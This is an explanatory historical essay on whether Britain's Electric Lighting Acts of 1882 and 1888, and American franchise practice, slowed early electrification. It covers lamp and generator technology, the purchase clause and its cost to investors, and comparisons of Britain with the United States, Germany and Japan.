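# Did early electricity safety and franchise laws slow electrification?

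## How did public electricity supply work in the 1880s, and why did it need legal permission?

Public electricity supply is the sale of electricity to many separate customers through a shared network of wires. Bowers, in *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry*, dates its start in Britain to about 1880, and in the first years customers used it almost entirely for lighting. Parliament passed a general Electric Lighting Act in 1882, when hardly anyone in Britain had yet bought current from a public supply. In the United States, city councils granted permission to each company individually.

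By 1890 American cities had far more electric lighting than British ones. People in the British industry blamed the 1882 Act, and many historians have agreed. Shiman (1993), in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s*, lists seven proposed explanations, including the Act, cheap British gas, a stock-market crash in 1882 and trouble over patents.

### Lamps and generators

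Early electrical companies sold two very different kinds of lamp. In an arc lamp, current jumps a small gap between two carbon rods, and the continuous spark gives the light. Shiman puts arc lamps at 1,500 to 6,000 candlepower (one candlepower is roughly the light of one candle), against about 16 for an ordinary gas burner. Lamps sold as 2,000 candlepower really gave about 550 to 600, but even that was much too bright for a living room, so arc lamps went into streets, factories and large shops. According to Hausman, Hertner and Wilkins in *Global Electrification*, engineers usually connected them one after another on a single loop with a common switch. This suited street lamps, which all come on at dusk, but not a household that wanted light in one room.

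Early incandescent lamps gave light from a thin carbon thread glowing inside a glass bulb. The carbon burned up if any air remained in the bulb, so the lamp needed a good vacuum pump, which the German chemist Hermann Sprengel invented in 1865. Joseph Swan demonstrated a workable lamp in London in February 1879, and Thomas Edison did the same in the United States eight months later. These lamps gave 10 to 20 candlepower, about as much light as a gas burner. Edison connected each lamp separately across the same pair of wires, so people could switch their own lamps on and off without affecting anyone else's.

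Both lamps needed a generator, or dynamo, which produces current by moving coils of wire and magnets past one another. Michael Faraday built the first in 1831. Generators became powerful enough for commercial use only after 1866–67, when several inventors found that a generator could use its own current to strengthen its magnets. By 1879 the Belgian engineer Zénobe-Théophile Gramme had sold more than a thousand. Coal-fired steam engines drove the generators in most lighting installations of the 1880s.

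### Isolated plants and central stations

The simplest way to use this equipment was in an isolated plant, a generator that lit only its owner's building, ship or factory. According to Sulzberger's *Thomas Edison's 1882 Pearl Street Generating Station*, Edison's first commercial isolated plant on land went into a New York printing firm in January 1881, with the dynamo in the basement. Mary Ann Hellrigel counts 330 Edison isolated plants in operation by May 1883 in IEEE-USA InSight. The buyer paid for the machinery and ran it, the seller carried little risk, and the wires never left the owner's property.

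The drawback of isolated plants was that every customer needed a boiler and an engine. The railroad magnate William H. Vanderbilt ordered one for his new mansion on Fifth Avenue, but during a test of the lights, crossed wires set fire to the wall covering. According to Edison, Mrs Vanderbilt then learned there was a boiler in the cellar and refused to live above it, so the whole installation was removed. A few years later the mansions took their light from a central station.

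A central station is a power plant that sells electricity to many customers through a network of wires. Some of the earliest, from the late 1870s, powered only arc lamps in streets. Bowers notes that by 1882 several of London's street-lighting companies were also supplying private houses along their routes. Edison wanted a larger system that would fully replace the gas company. His Pearl Street station, in New York's financial district, opened on 4 September 1882 with six dynamos that could light 7,200 lamps. On the first day it had about 85 customers and 400 lamps. Within a year it had 513 customers and about 10,000 lamps, more than the dynamos could light at once, so the company must have relied on customers not all using their lamps at the same time.

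Edison's system ran at 110 volts, and this low voltage kept it small. The power a wire delivers is the voltage times the current, but the power it wastes as heat rises with the square of the current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same lamps, so the same wire wastes a quarter as much. At 110 volts, each Pearl Street dynamo supplied around 900 amperes at full load, so the company had to buy very thick copper or keep its customers close by. Edison soon moved to a 220-volt arrangement that saved much of the copper. Alternating current, which engineers could raise to a high voltage for transmission and lower again near the customer, began to compete in the mid-1880s. Until then, a central station was best placed in the middle of a crowded district, where the streets were most awkward to dig up.

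### Why the streets mattered

The Pearl Street network needed about 80,000 feet of underground conductors, some fifteen miles, and Sulzberger calls the distribution system the most expensive part of the project. According to the Thomas A. Edison Papers, crews started digging in September 1881, stopped when the ground froze, resumed in February, and then had 946 buildings to connect. Smaller towns could use overhead wires instead. Of the thirteen central stations that Edison's construction department built in 1883 and 1884, nine did, and the four with underground networks were in the four largest towns. But the poles also stood in the street. A company could avoid the street only by stringing wires from roof to roof with the owners' consent, as one Liverpool company did.

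A private company had no right to dig up a public road. In *The State and Electrical Distribution*, Gordon strongly doubted that even British local authorities could open the streets for electric cables before 1882 without risking prosecution for nuisance. Gas companies had solved the same problem decades earlier by going to Parliament. Under the *Gasworks Clauses Act, 1847*, in the Irish Statute Book, a gas company could break up streets and lay pipes within its district if it accepted supervision, did as little damage as possible and paid compensation for any damage it did.

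In New York the Board of Aldermen, the elected city council, controlled the use of the streets, even for small objects. The City Record, the city's official journal, shows that in April 1881 the aldermen voted to allow a barber's pole at 2 Astor Place, no more than six inches thick and ten feet high, for as long as the council pleased. Edison wanted to use the streets on a much larger scale, and he sought city officials' support first. His *Draft to New York City Board of Aldermen*, a letter of 18 December 1880, invited them to his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey. About forty came, saw the lamps and ate a dinner from Delmonico's. Edison's company got its permission the following April.

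### Gas, and why networks drift towards monopoly

Edison meant to take the lighting business from gas companies. In 1812 the Prince Regent granted a twenty-one-year charter to the first gas-lighting utility, which served London, and by the 1880s companies in most cities piped gas made from coal into homes, shops and street lamps. Gas gave a yellow light, heated the room and fouled the air, but it was cheap, especially in Britain, and customers could already turn it on at the wall. Edison deliberately copied the design of the gas system and targeted indoor lighting, which Hellrigel puts at 90 per cent of the market for artificial light.

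Before gas, households bought candles or lamp oil for lighting, and any number of shops could sell them. Gas came through a network of pipes. Henry Sidgwick observed in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1883) that gas, like a town's water, had made it economically important to put the whole supply under one management.

Electricity networks had high fixed costs, meaning costs that stay the same however much a company sells. If a network costs *F* to build and each lamp costs *c* to run, the average cost of serving *q* lamps is *F*/*q* + *c*, which falls as *q* rises. The Edison company spent about $300,000 on its Pearl Street buildings, station and network, or about $750 a lamp for the 400 lamps it served on the first day and $30 a lamp for the 10,000 it served a year later. A rival that laid a second set of cables in the same streets would have to spend a similar sum to share the same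 customers, and both companies would have higher costs per lamp than one company serving everybody. Economists call such an industry a natural monopoly. *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (McNish, 2026) traces the concept to the late nineteenth century, when economists needed to explain why railroads, telecommunications and electric power did not behave as their theory of competition predicted.

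How far the natural monopoly argument applied in the 1880s is debatable. A supply company might have the only cables in the street and still compete with gas in every room, and a large customer could always buy an isolated plant. Gordon, who worked in the electrical business and wrote his essay for a book against socialism, thought this competition made a legal maximum price hardly necessary at first. By contrast, a Cato Institute history of American utility regulation describes the view that some cities granted so many permissions that they ended up with torn-up streets and unused wires. McNish advises judging natural monopoly asset by asset, not firm by firm. By that test, the cables under a street qualify much better than the dynamos and lamps at either end, which many competing firms made and sold.

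### Equipment makers and supply companies

Two businesses grew up around these assets, and the Edison interests kept them legally separate. The Edison Electric Light Company held the patents, and sister companies made the lamps, dynamos and conductors. The Edison Electric Illuminating Company of New York, formed in December 1880, leased the patents, built Pearl Street and sold the light. Elsewhere, local investors formed supply companies. According to Hellrigel, under Edison's 1883 terms a local company gave 20 per cent of its stock and 5 per cent in cash for a licence, and agreed to buy Edison equipment at 12 per cent above cost.

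A supply company invested its money in one town and waited years to recover it, so its survival depended heavily on the terms of its legal permission. An equipment maker depended less on those terms, because it could sell isolated plants or export its products if supply companies stopped buying. The two could also want different things from a law. Gordon says that the companies that petitioned Parliament in 1882 were mainly patent owners seeking the widest possible market for their lamps and dynamos, and that their bills took little account of the duties of a permanent public service.

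### Franchise, ownership and safety rules

Franchise rules, one of three groups of early rules, settle who may supply electricity, where, and for how long. A franchise is legal permission to supply an area and use its streets, usually with conditions. The New York City Board of Aldermen's 1881 statute let Edison's supply company lay cables and put up lampposts, and an addendum dated 3 May 1881 charged one cent per foot of underground cable. On 80,000 feet that would be about $800, a trivial sum compared with the $300,000 for the station and its network. The permission was not exclusive, and in separate resolutions of the same date the aldermen let two competitors, Brush Electric and US Electric, lay wires too.

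Price and ownership rules govern what a supplier may earn and who ends up with the business. Shiman describes how British law fixed gas companies' dividends at 10 per cent of capital and let a company pay more only if it cut the price of gas, with a set increase in dividends for a given price cut. The most disputed part of the 1882 Act was an ownership rule, the right of a local authority to buy out a private electricity supplier after twenty-one years.

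Safety rules aim to prevent shocks and fires. On the day Pearl Street opened in New York, private fire insurers required an inspection of each customer's wiring. The *New York Times* reported that they had only one expert to do this, so only about a third of the district had light that evening. In Britain, the 1882 Act let the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for commerce, write safety regulations and send inspectors.

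One statute can contain all of these, as the 1882 Act did, and people who hated one part of it could accept another. Gordon, for example, called the Board of Trade's regulations stringent "and very properly so", but was angry about the purchase terms. So evidence that the Act as a whole did harm would not show which clause was responsible.

### What it means for a law to slow a technology

Saying that a law slowed electrification means comparing what happened with what would have happened without that law, which historians and economists call a counterfactual. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so they have to estimate it from other comparisons, and the obvious ones are unreliable. Comparing Britain before and after August 1882 mixes the effects of the Act with those of the crash in electrical shares that same year. Britain and the United States differed in gas prices and much else, so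 comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the law either.

Whether the 1882 Act slowed electrification depends on what it is compared with. If Parliament had passed nothing, companies would still have had no clear right to open the streets, and Britain might have had fewer central stations than it did. The useful comparison is usually with a different law, such as one that granted the same street powers with a longer tenure or a better price when the tenure ended. The Act may have done a good deal of damage compared with a law like that, even if it may have helped compared with no law.

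The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Hausman and colleagues point out that China was the world's second-largest producer of electricity in 2003 but ranked far below Norway, the leader, in consumption per person. For the 1880s, a historian might count central stations, lamps, connected households or money invested. A law that discouraged central stations but did not restrict isolated plants could greatly reduce the number of stations while the number of lamps in mills, hotels and ships kept rising.

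The size of a slowdown also depends on when it is measured. If a law holds a country back for six years and the country then catches up, the gap will be very large in the sixth year but may be gone twenty years later. The slowdown can therefore mean how many lamps were missing in a given year, or how many years late the country reached a given level.

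## What did Britain's Electric Lighting Act require, and what changed in 1888?

The Electric Lighting Act became law on 18 August 1882. It let a supply company lay cables under public streets, but in return the company took on duties towards its district and accepted the council's right to buy it out after 21 years. Hardly anyone supplied electricity on these terms, and Parliament amended them in 1888. Historians disagree about how much a company would get under the amended law when a council bought it, and about whether a council could keep a company out.

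### Getting permission

Parliament put off general legislation in 1879, when a select committee thought it too early, and instead let seven local authorities experiment with limited sums. By 1882, Gordon writes, electric companies, gas companies and town councils were all promoting their own bills, and the government brought in one law for everybody.

The Electric Lighting Act mainly affected suppliers who wanted to dig up streets. They needed either a licence or a provisional order from the Board of Trade. The Act left everyone else unrestricted, according to *The Electric Lighting Bills of 1883*, an article in the trade journal *The Telegraphic Journal and Electrical Review*.

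A licence lasted up to seven years, and the local authority had to consent to the grant and to each renewal. Few companies wanted one. In July 1884 Joseph Chamberlain, President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that the Board had received ten applications in two years and was about to grant its first licence, for Colchester. His answer is in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

A provisional order could run indefinitely, subject to the purchase clause, and didn't require the council's consent. The company gave notice by 1 July, received its order the next spring and waited for Parliament to confirm it in the summer, when the council could still oppose it. The Board received 106 applications in the first year, 23 of them from local authorities. Van der Werf (2003), in *Repeated Regulatory Failures, Electric Utilities in the UK, 1882-1934*, notes that for the street powers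 that came with an order, Parliament applied parts of the Gasworks Clauses Acts of 1847 and 1871, replacing "gas" with "electricity" and "pipe" with "electric line".

Local authorities had easier terms. They could apply for orders themselves, pay for the works out of local taxes or loans, and never face a compulsory purchase. In July 1882, one MP worried that they would spend speculatively without asking the ratepayers (Hansard). Kennedy and Delargy (2011), in *Shorting the Future*, describe the local authorities' position as a right of first refusal, but add that Parliament also meant to stop them from blocking companies unreasonably, for example to protect a municipal gasworks.

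The Board deferred to councils even where the law gave them no veto. In April 1883 the local board for the Strand, in London's theatre district, announced that it wanted no provisional order, only a licence for the Jablochkoff company. The Board held an inquiry, at which Jablochkoff's representatives declined to explain the company's finances. The Board then gave the Strand to the Swan company, but added a clause that would cancel the order if Jablochkoff got a licence within six months. A Commons committee removed the clause. According to the Telegraphic Journal, the Strand was the only place in that first round where a company got a district against the local board's wishes.

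### What a company had to promise

The Board modelled its other orders on the one for Chelsea. Each order split the district into two areas. The company had to light the first within two years. After that, the local authority could require the company to light the second, and the company forfeited that area if it did not. Within each area, the company had to supply anyone who would pay, without favouring some customers over others or insisting on a particular lamp. Safety rules limited alternating current to 100 volts and continuous current to 200.

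Each order also named the capital that the company had to set aside for the district. Within six months, the company had to deposit 10 to 30 per cent of that capital or give security for the same amount, quite possibly before it had sold any light.

The maximum price was the lightest of these duties. The Board deliberately set it high, reasoning that an order did not grant a monopoly and that it could let in a rival if a company overcharged. Edison's maximum in central London was 9d. (nine old pence) per unit, while another firm told the Commons committee it would supply the same district at a maximum of 6d. Changing a maximum required a new order or Act. Van der Werf finds that by 1919 the most common maximum was 8d., and only two of the 296 suppliers that reported their average revenue took more than that per unit. So the price limit probably did little to protect customers or hurt companies.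 The threat of a rival was also weak, because a second set of cables was expensive.

### The gas companies and the purchase clause

Parliament had relied on competition before, with gas. In a Lords debate of March 1888, recorded in Hansard, a speaker who was almost certainly the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, recalled that Parliament had let the gas companies charge "enormous prices" because it trusted in competition that did not exist. He said it had made similar promises to London's water companies and could not get out of them. He called these "exceedingly bad bargains" and thought some caution over electricity was reasonable. Chamberlain had faced the same problem when he dealt with private gas companies as mayor of Birmingham.

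Buying out a monopoly at its full business value doesn't get rid of the overcharge. Suppose a gas company earns an extra £5,000 a year because its customers have nowhere else to go. A buyer who wants a 5 per cent return will pay £100,000 for that extra income. If the buyer is a council, it borrows the £100,000, and the townspeople go on paying the £5,000 as interest on the loan.

Section 27 of the 1882 Act let a local authority require an electricity company to sell to it after 21 years. The authority had six months to do so, and got another chance every seven years after that. It would pay the fair market value of the land, buildings, works, materials and plant, with an arbitrator settling disputes, but nothing for goodwill, for past or future profits, or for the sale being compulsory. Parliament took the clause almost word for word from the Tramways Act of 1870.

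The arbitrator had to consider the plant's condition and its suitability for the business, so critics were unfair to call this scrap value. A working dynamo was valued as working equipment. But the price included nothing for the company's customers or earning power.

There was a respectable case for the clause, since a cheap purchase at the end was a substitute for controlling profits in the meantime. Sir John Jenkins complained in the Commons in August 1882, according to Hansard, that the electricity bill put no limit on profits, whereas gas and water bills restricted prices. The *Economist* had argued in July, in a passage cited by Kennedy and Delargy, that companies would have "a double gain" if they kept their monopoly profits for 21 years and then sold on the basis of future earnings.

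### From seven years to twenty-one

The government's first bill, printed in April 1882, gave a company only seven years before the council could buy it out, with another chance every five years after that. Ministers told the select committee that the number of years was open to discussion, but they treated compulsory purchase on these terms as essential. After hearing from the companies and the councils, the committee settled on 15 years, which the House of Lords raised to 21.

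When the bill came back to the Commons on 14 August, Jenkins objected that fifteen years had been a compromise and that every company except Edison's had accepted it. Sir John Lubbock, a banker and MP, replied that the chairmen of the Hammond and Swan companies had both protested. Another MP, Lewis Dillwyn, thought even fifteen years was far too long for a science less than fifteen years old. He expected a long monopoly to stop the technology from advancing.

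Chamberlain had changed his mind. He said the committee had pictured small experiments, covering a street or a few houses, for which fifteen years was enough. In the few months since, companies had begun planning installations that might cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, and he doubted that anyone would invest that much for so short a time. He objected to giving every small scheme 21 years, so he proposed rewording the Lords' amendment to make 21 years the maximum, and the Commons agreed.

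The engineer Sir Frederick Bramwell's comments show how much the number of years mattered to people in the business. According to Kennedy and Delargy, he told the parliamentary committee in 1882 that 21 years would be adequate. On 21 July, when the bill still allowed only 15, he described it in a letter to *The Times*, reprinted as *Something more than the electric lighting bill*, as the beginning of the end for public works built with private capital. He later blamed the Act for the industry's troubles, although it allowed the 21 years he had called adequate.

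### What the clause cost an investor

£1 received later is worth less than £1 received today, because an investor could earn a return on today's money in the meantime. If that return is *r* a year, £1 due in *T* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*T* now. Kennedy and Delargy's 2011 paper takes 6 per cent as the best estimate of what investors in British company shares earned in the late nineteenth century. At 6 per cent, £1 due in 21 years is worth about 29p in decimal money, and £1 due in 42 years about 9p.

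If a station was worth £200,000 as a business and the council bought it for the £50,000 its plant was worth, the owners would lose £150,000. The table gives the value of that loss to someone deciding whether to invest at the start, for each term that Parliament considered or adopted.

| Years before purchase | Loss today at 3% | Loss today at 6% | Loss today at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (first bill) | £122,000 | £100,000 | £77,000 |
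| 15 (Commons) | £96,000 | £63,000 | £36,000 |
| 21 (1882 Act) | £81,000 | £44,000 | £20,000 |
| 42 (1888 Act) | £43,000 | £13,000 | £3,000 |

Government bonds returned roughly 3 per cent, and investors in a new and risky industry would have wanted a good deal more. The 6 and 10 per cent columns are therefore the realistic ones, and in those the 1882 clause imposed a moderate cost. A business worth £200,000 at 6 per cent earns £12,000 a year. If it earned that from the first day, the clause would cut its value to investors by 22 per cent, to about £156,000.

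Gordon expected a supply company to earn nothing for two years and very little for two or three more. If the same station earned nothing for its first five years, it would be worth about £149,000 at the start without the clause and £105,000 with it, a cut of 30 per cent. The clause therefore hurt companies most where customers were slow to come, as most people expected them to be for electric light.

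These figures assume that the council was certain to buy, but it could decline. If investors put the chance of purchase at one in two, the expected loss halves. Only the council had this choice, though. Gordon summarized the arrangement as "heads they win, tails you lose", because the council could buy a successful station and leave a failed one with its owners.

An article in *The Times* that Gordon quotes pointed out that a company would need a sinking fund, built up from yearly savings, to replace the capital it would not get back. To recover £100,000 at 3 per cent interest, it would have to set aside about £3,500 a year for 21 years, or about £1,200 a year for 42. This would raise the price of electricity, and some customers would stay with gas.

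The clause also discouraged spending late in the term. Suppose a new engine costs £10,000 and adds £2,000 a year to profits. It earns £32,000 before the council can buy the system if the company installs it in the fifth year, but only £6,000 if the company waits until the eighteenth. If the arbitrator then values the used engine at £3,000, the company has lost money on it. *The Times* noted that the arbitrator might also allow nothing for the old machine the new one had replaced, though it could still have been earning. Money spent on finding new customers would be even harder to recover, because it bought no plant and so added nothing to the price. A longer term would only postpone the problem, because the same calculation applies in the last years before any purchase date.

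### Complaints to the Board of Trade

The companies' first organised complaint was about the deposits. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) describes a delegation from the Edison and Swan companies that called on the Board of Trade in April 1883. Chamberlain told them that the deposits were meant to keep out "speculators", people with "no knowledge, no ability, and no means".

He had some reason to worry. That July, according to Hansard, the MP Sir George Campbell protested in the Commons that an electric lighting company was hawking its provisional orders for sale. But the Board did not enforce the deadline strictly. Chamberlain's answer in Hansard's *Electric Lighting Provisional Orders* shows that by spring 1884 the Board had given the merged Edison and Swan companies until October to pay on all their districts except South Kensington, where the local authority objected. It had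 refused the Metropolitan Brush company any extra time, but had not begun to revoke anybody's order. That summer Chamberlain reported that 73 orders were in force and that nobody had begun to supply electricity under any of them.

In November 1884 a larger delegation asked the Board to curb obstruction by local authorities, allow 42 years before compulsory purchase, and make any buyer pay for the company as a going concern. Kennedy and Delargy write that Chamberlain then set in motion the legislation that addressed these concerns, but this overstates how closely the outcome matched the requests.

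In 1886 a Lords committee considered three bills. Lord Rayleigh's would have put electricity companies on the gas companies' sliding scale of prices and dividends, and allowed purchase only if both sides agreed on terms. Lord Ashford's kept compulsory purchase but delayed it for 41 years and set the price at the company's value as a going concern. The government's bill would have delayed purchase for thirty years, perhaps more, without changing the price terms.

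Bankers and other financial witnesses said that only the first two bills would attract capital. Town councils opposed both. The Board's permanent secretary, Henry Calcraft, took the councils' side on price. In evidence that van der Werf quotes, he warned that a going-concern purchase would cost the councils "a very large" and unnecessary sum. The general election and the Irish question then left Parliament no time for electricity. According to Hansard, Chamberlain's successor Sir Michael Hicks Beach said in February 1888 that 74 orders had been granted since 1882, 59 of them to companies, and that he knew of none in use.

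### The 1888 Act: the price

The following month Lord Thurlow asked the House of Lords to approve a bill that extended the 21 years to 42. The bill also included goodwill in the price. Thurlow offered to remove that clause because it had been an obstacle and because the longer term made the price less important. The government's spokesman agreed to support the bill on that condition. One peer doubted that a longer term alone would be enough. He suggested borrowing a formula from India, where the government could buy a railway at its average share price over the previous seven years, but nobody took up the idea.

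The bill became law on 28 June 1888. Section 2 gave companies 42 years before they could be bought out, with further opportunities to purchase every ten years. It kept the 1882 basis for the price but added that the arbitrator should take into account that the plant was "ready for immediate working".

An engine bolted down and connected to its cables is worth more than the same engine in a dealer's yard, and the new phrase in section 2 let the company claim the difference. In the example above, this might have raised the price from £50,000 to, say, £60,000, but the business would still have been worth £200,000. Van der Werf writes that the new terms included prospective profits, and many short accounts describe the change as a move to going-concern value, but the wording of section 2 does not support this. The Lords debate also points against it, since Thurlow openly gave up goodwill to get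 his 42 years.

Thurlow's bargain helped the companies more than it appeared to. At a 6 per cent discount rate, the longer term cut the cost of the clause in the example from £44,000 to £13,000, a reduction of about 70 per cent, without changing what the council would pay.

Some companies negotiated going-concern terms after 1888 under Section 3, which let the Board vary the purchase terms where the company and the council agreed. Liverpool's supply company received its full permission in 1889 on condition that the council could buy it as a going concern after 21 years. That gave the company a better price than the Act did, but a shorter term. The council bought it early, in 1896, paying £405,000 for shares with a face value of £250,000, according to Kennedy and Delargy.

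### The 1888 Act: the council's veto

Under section 1 of the 1888 Act, the Board could grant a provisional order only with the local authority's consent, unless it decided that in all the circumstances it should dispense with that consent. The 1882 Act had not required consent for an order. Kennedy and Delargy, in their 2025 article, write that the 1888 Act reduced the scope for local obstruction, and van der Werf credits it with giving the Board power to override an unwilling council. That power existed, but only as an exception to the new consent requirement. On paper, the amendment made councils stronger, which on this point was the opposite of what the 1884 delegation had asked for.

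The practical change was smaller, because the Board had been consulting councils all along. The Board did sometimes use the override. In July 1889, according to Hansard, a minister asked about one such case called the Act "properly stringent" on the point and said a special report to Parliament was at the printers.

Gordon claims that a year later the veto had become absolute. Companies and councils applied for more than a hundred orders in the 1890 session, and he says the Board granted none without the council's written consent. In Barrow-in-Furness, the council owned the gasworks and objected that nobody in the town wanted electric light. The applicant had canvassed the town and found enough customers to justify a station, but the Board accepted the objection and refused the order. Gordon was arguing against municipal trading, so he may have picked the worst cases. He also reports that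 companies had obtained full-length orders for most of the important London parishes, where no local authority owned a gasworks.

Companies began raising money for supply again around the time of the amendment. If the new law encouraged them, the longer term is the most likely reason, because the price had barely changed and councils now had more power to refuse.

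## How far did Britain fall behind, and compared with whom?

In the early 1890s the United States had more than twenty times as many central stations per person as Britain, while Germany had only about 40 per cent more than Britain. On this measure, Britain lagged mostly behind the United States. Other measures rank the countries differently, and by the 1930s a smaller share of homes had electricity in the United States than in Germany or Japan.

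### How the gap opened

Britain started early. Edison's British company had a demonstration station working at Holborn Viaduct in London by March 1882, about six months before Pearl Street opened. Most of the stations that followed were outside Britain. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* lists Edison plants in Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and New York State by the end of 1883, and others in Milan, Amsterdam, Brussels and St Petersburg. Berlin signed a franchise with the German Edison Company in 1884 (Li 2024, *The rise and fall of Japan's municipal electricity regulation, 1889–1939*).

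Kennedy and Delargy write that by early 1888, six companies and a few municipalities offered a public supply in Britain. Edison had established 149 public stations by then, and his American rivals had scores more. So the gap opened in the five or six years after 1882.

The table shows the position around 1890. The American figures and the British station count for 1889 come from Shiman. The later British count comes from the *List of Electric Lighting Central Stations in Great Britain*, in New Zealand's parliamentary papers of 1893, which has 46 entries for Great Britain and three for Ireland. The German count is from Herzig, in *Statistik der öffentlichen Elektrizitätsversorgung Deutschlands 1890–1913*, which reconstructs the country's public supply from trade surveys and directories. The rates per person use the censuses of 1890 and 1891, which found about 33 million people in Great Britain,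 63 million in the United States and 49 million in Germany.

| | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central stations | 25 (1889); 46 (about 1892) | almost 2,000 (1891) | 98 (1892) |
| Stations per million people | 0.8; 1.4 | 31 | 2.0 |
| Arc lamps (1890) | 700, on streets only | 235,000, for all uses | – |

A much larger share of Britons than of Americans lived in towns, which ought to have favoured Britain. The gap with Germany was smaller than it looks from the raw numbers, because German supply was growing so fast. Germany went from 98 stations in 1892 to 275 in 1895, a rise of about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, Britain's 46 stations put it roughly two years behind.

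### What counts as a station

Some generators served several buildings without running wires across a street. The engineer Killingworth Hedges explains in *Central-Station Electric Lighting* that people in the United States and Germany called these "block stations", and that they needed no permission from the local authorities. Herzig left them out of the German count, although some sold light to their neighbours and were strictly speaking public suppliers. If the American count includes them, the difference in definition explains part of the American lead. It can't explain most of it, because even if half the American stations were block stations, the United States would still have had about eleven times as many other stations per person as Britain.

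Older German counts were much less complete because some historians relied on statistics from the power stations' association, which covered only its members. Those statistics show 94 stations for 1900, while Herzig found 1,002.

Counts of central stations also leave out isolated plants. German industry's own plants had almost ten times the generating capacity of public stations in 1895, and still had about three and a half times as much in 1913.

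Stations also varied widely in size. The British companies in the *List of Electric Lighting Central Stations in Great Britain* had roughly 600,000 incandescent lamps connected, about three-quarters of them in London. The Westminster company alone had 98,320 on three stations, while the company at Thetford, in Norfolk, had 450. London had about 110 lamps for every 1,000 people and the rest of Great Britain about five, so Britain's lag would have looked quite different in London than elsewhere in the country.

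Most of the London companies reported their lamps as 8 candlepower, so anyone comparing them with a count of 16-candlepower lamps would have to halve the British number first.

### Arc lamps and trams

The often-cited figures of 235,000 arc lamps in the United States and 700 in Britain in 1890 cover different things. The American figure includes arc lamps of every kind, including those in shops and factories, while the British figure includes only street lamps. The resulting gap of about 180 times per person therefore leaves out the lamps of British companies' private customers. The Halifax company, for example, had 80 arc lamps in use around 1892, none of them on the streets.

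In the same paper, Shiman cites a survey that allows a fairer comparison, covering what 56 American cities paid for arc lighting in 1887. Those cities had 9,472 lamps, more than thirteen times the number on all of Britain's streets three years later. So America's lead in street lighting was very large, but the figure of 235,000 doesn't show how large.

Tramways are harder to compare. Kennedy and Delargy say that by 1890 Britain had fewer miles of electrified tram and railway track than the United States and Germany, after adjusting for population, but they do not say by how much. Any gap was then very new. Siemens had run an electric line at a Berlin exhibition in 1879, and a six-mile line between Portrush and Bushmills in Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, was ready in 1883. The first electric tramway to work well across a city was Frank Sprague's in Richmond, Virginia, in the spring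 of 1888.

Trams mattered to power stations because they used current during the day, when few people needed lamps. In the early 1890s, tram motors made up well over 70 per cent of the connected load (the combined power rating of all customers' equipment) at the German stations that reported what their customers used. Herzig warns that these stations were few and in the larger cities, so the true national share was probably much lower. The share settled at about a quarter after 1900.

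### Britain and Germany before the First World War

Once some stations were a hundred times larger than others, the number of stations was a poor measure of how much electricity a country had. A region could have many stations because it was well supplied or because its supply was split among small ones. Small stations in Bavaria made up about a third of all German stations, yet Bavaria was not the centre of German supply. Works of more than 1,000 kilowatts held nearly 90 per cent of capacity in Prussia, which had most of the coal, and about 64 per cent in Bavaria.

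Output per person avoids this problem, but the early figures are poor. Herzig found estimates of German public output in 1913 ranging from just under 2.0 to 4.5 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 30 to 67 kWh for each of Germany's roughly 67 million people. *British Electricity History*, Bloomfield's guide to the country's public supply, puts British consumption at 50 kWh a head in 1915. That is near the middle of the German range, so these figures cannot show which country was ahead.

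Adjusting the numbers does not settle the comparison either. The British figure is for a year of war production, so correcting for that would favour Germany. The German figures are for output, some of which was lost in the wires before it reached customers, so correcting for that would favour Britain. The sizes of both corrections are unknown. Public stations produced only about a third of Germany's electricity in 1913, and industry generated the rest for itself. If industry generated a smaller share of Britain's electricity, Germany was ahead overall.

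A large gap in consumption in these years could mean a lag of only a few years. British consumption was 1 kWh a head in 1895 and grew by about 22 per cent a year over the next two decades. At that rate consumption doubles every three and a half years, so a country using half as much electricity a head as its neighbour is only three and a half years behind.

### Electricity in factories

For factories, the comparison with the United States is much clearer. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, estimated how much electricity manufacturers used per worker in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan between 1902 and 1938. For most of that time, American factories used about three times as much per worker as European ones. In the early 1920s the other four countries used roughly as much per worker as the United States had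 in 1907, and in the mid-1930s they used as much as it had in 1920. Britain was therefore about fifteen years behind the United States, as were Germany, France and Japan.

Earlier studies had usually measured the capacity of electric motors running on purchased electricity instead. Ristuccia and Solomou object that this measure misses motors powered by a factory's own generator, and that a motor running two shifts does twice the work of the same motor running one. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright had concluded in 2003 that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as far in British manufacturing as in American. Both findings can be right, because British manufacturers may have brought electricity into about as many factories and processes as the Americans had while still using far less of it per worker.

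### Homes and consumption in the 1930s

The next table shows figures for the 1930s. The British, German and Japanese figures and the American household share come from Li. The American figure for output per person comes from *Electric Power*, a newspaper report of 1930.

| | Britain | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households with electricity, about 1935 | – | 68% | 85% | 89% |
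| Factories using electric power | – | – | 72% (1933) | 89% (1930) |
| kWh per person per year | 370 (1931) | 813 (1930) | 472 (1931) | 393 (1936) |

The United States ranks last of three countries on the share of households with electricity but first of four on electricity per person. Most American farms still had no power line, which lowered the household share, while Americans who had electricity used a lot of it. Japan ranked high on households and low on electricity per person. A home with one lamp counts as connected, as does a home with a cooker and a refrigerator, and a factory with one small motor counts as using electric power.

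The contrast between Kyoto and Berlin in 1915 is even sharper. According to Li, almost every home in Kyoto had electricity, against 5.5 per cent of homes in Berlin. Yet Berlin was one of the world's leading electrical cities, where Siemens and AEG, the former German Edison Company, made equipment and electric trams ran in the streets. Another common measure, the population of a company's supply area, would have hidden this gap. Herzig notes that when asked for that figure, the Berlin company gave the population of the whole city, though it served only part of it.

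The consumption figures are also somewhat unreliable. The Japanese number is for 1936, while the British and German ones are for 1931, in the middle of the slump, so the comparison favours Japan. The British number is hard to reconcile with the figures in Bloomfield, where consumption rises from 76 kWh a head in 1920 to 747 in 1947. Growth at a constant rate would give about 190 for 1931, about half of Li's 370. Li's figure probably includes electricity that factories and railways generated for themselves.

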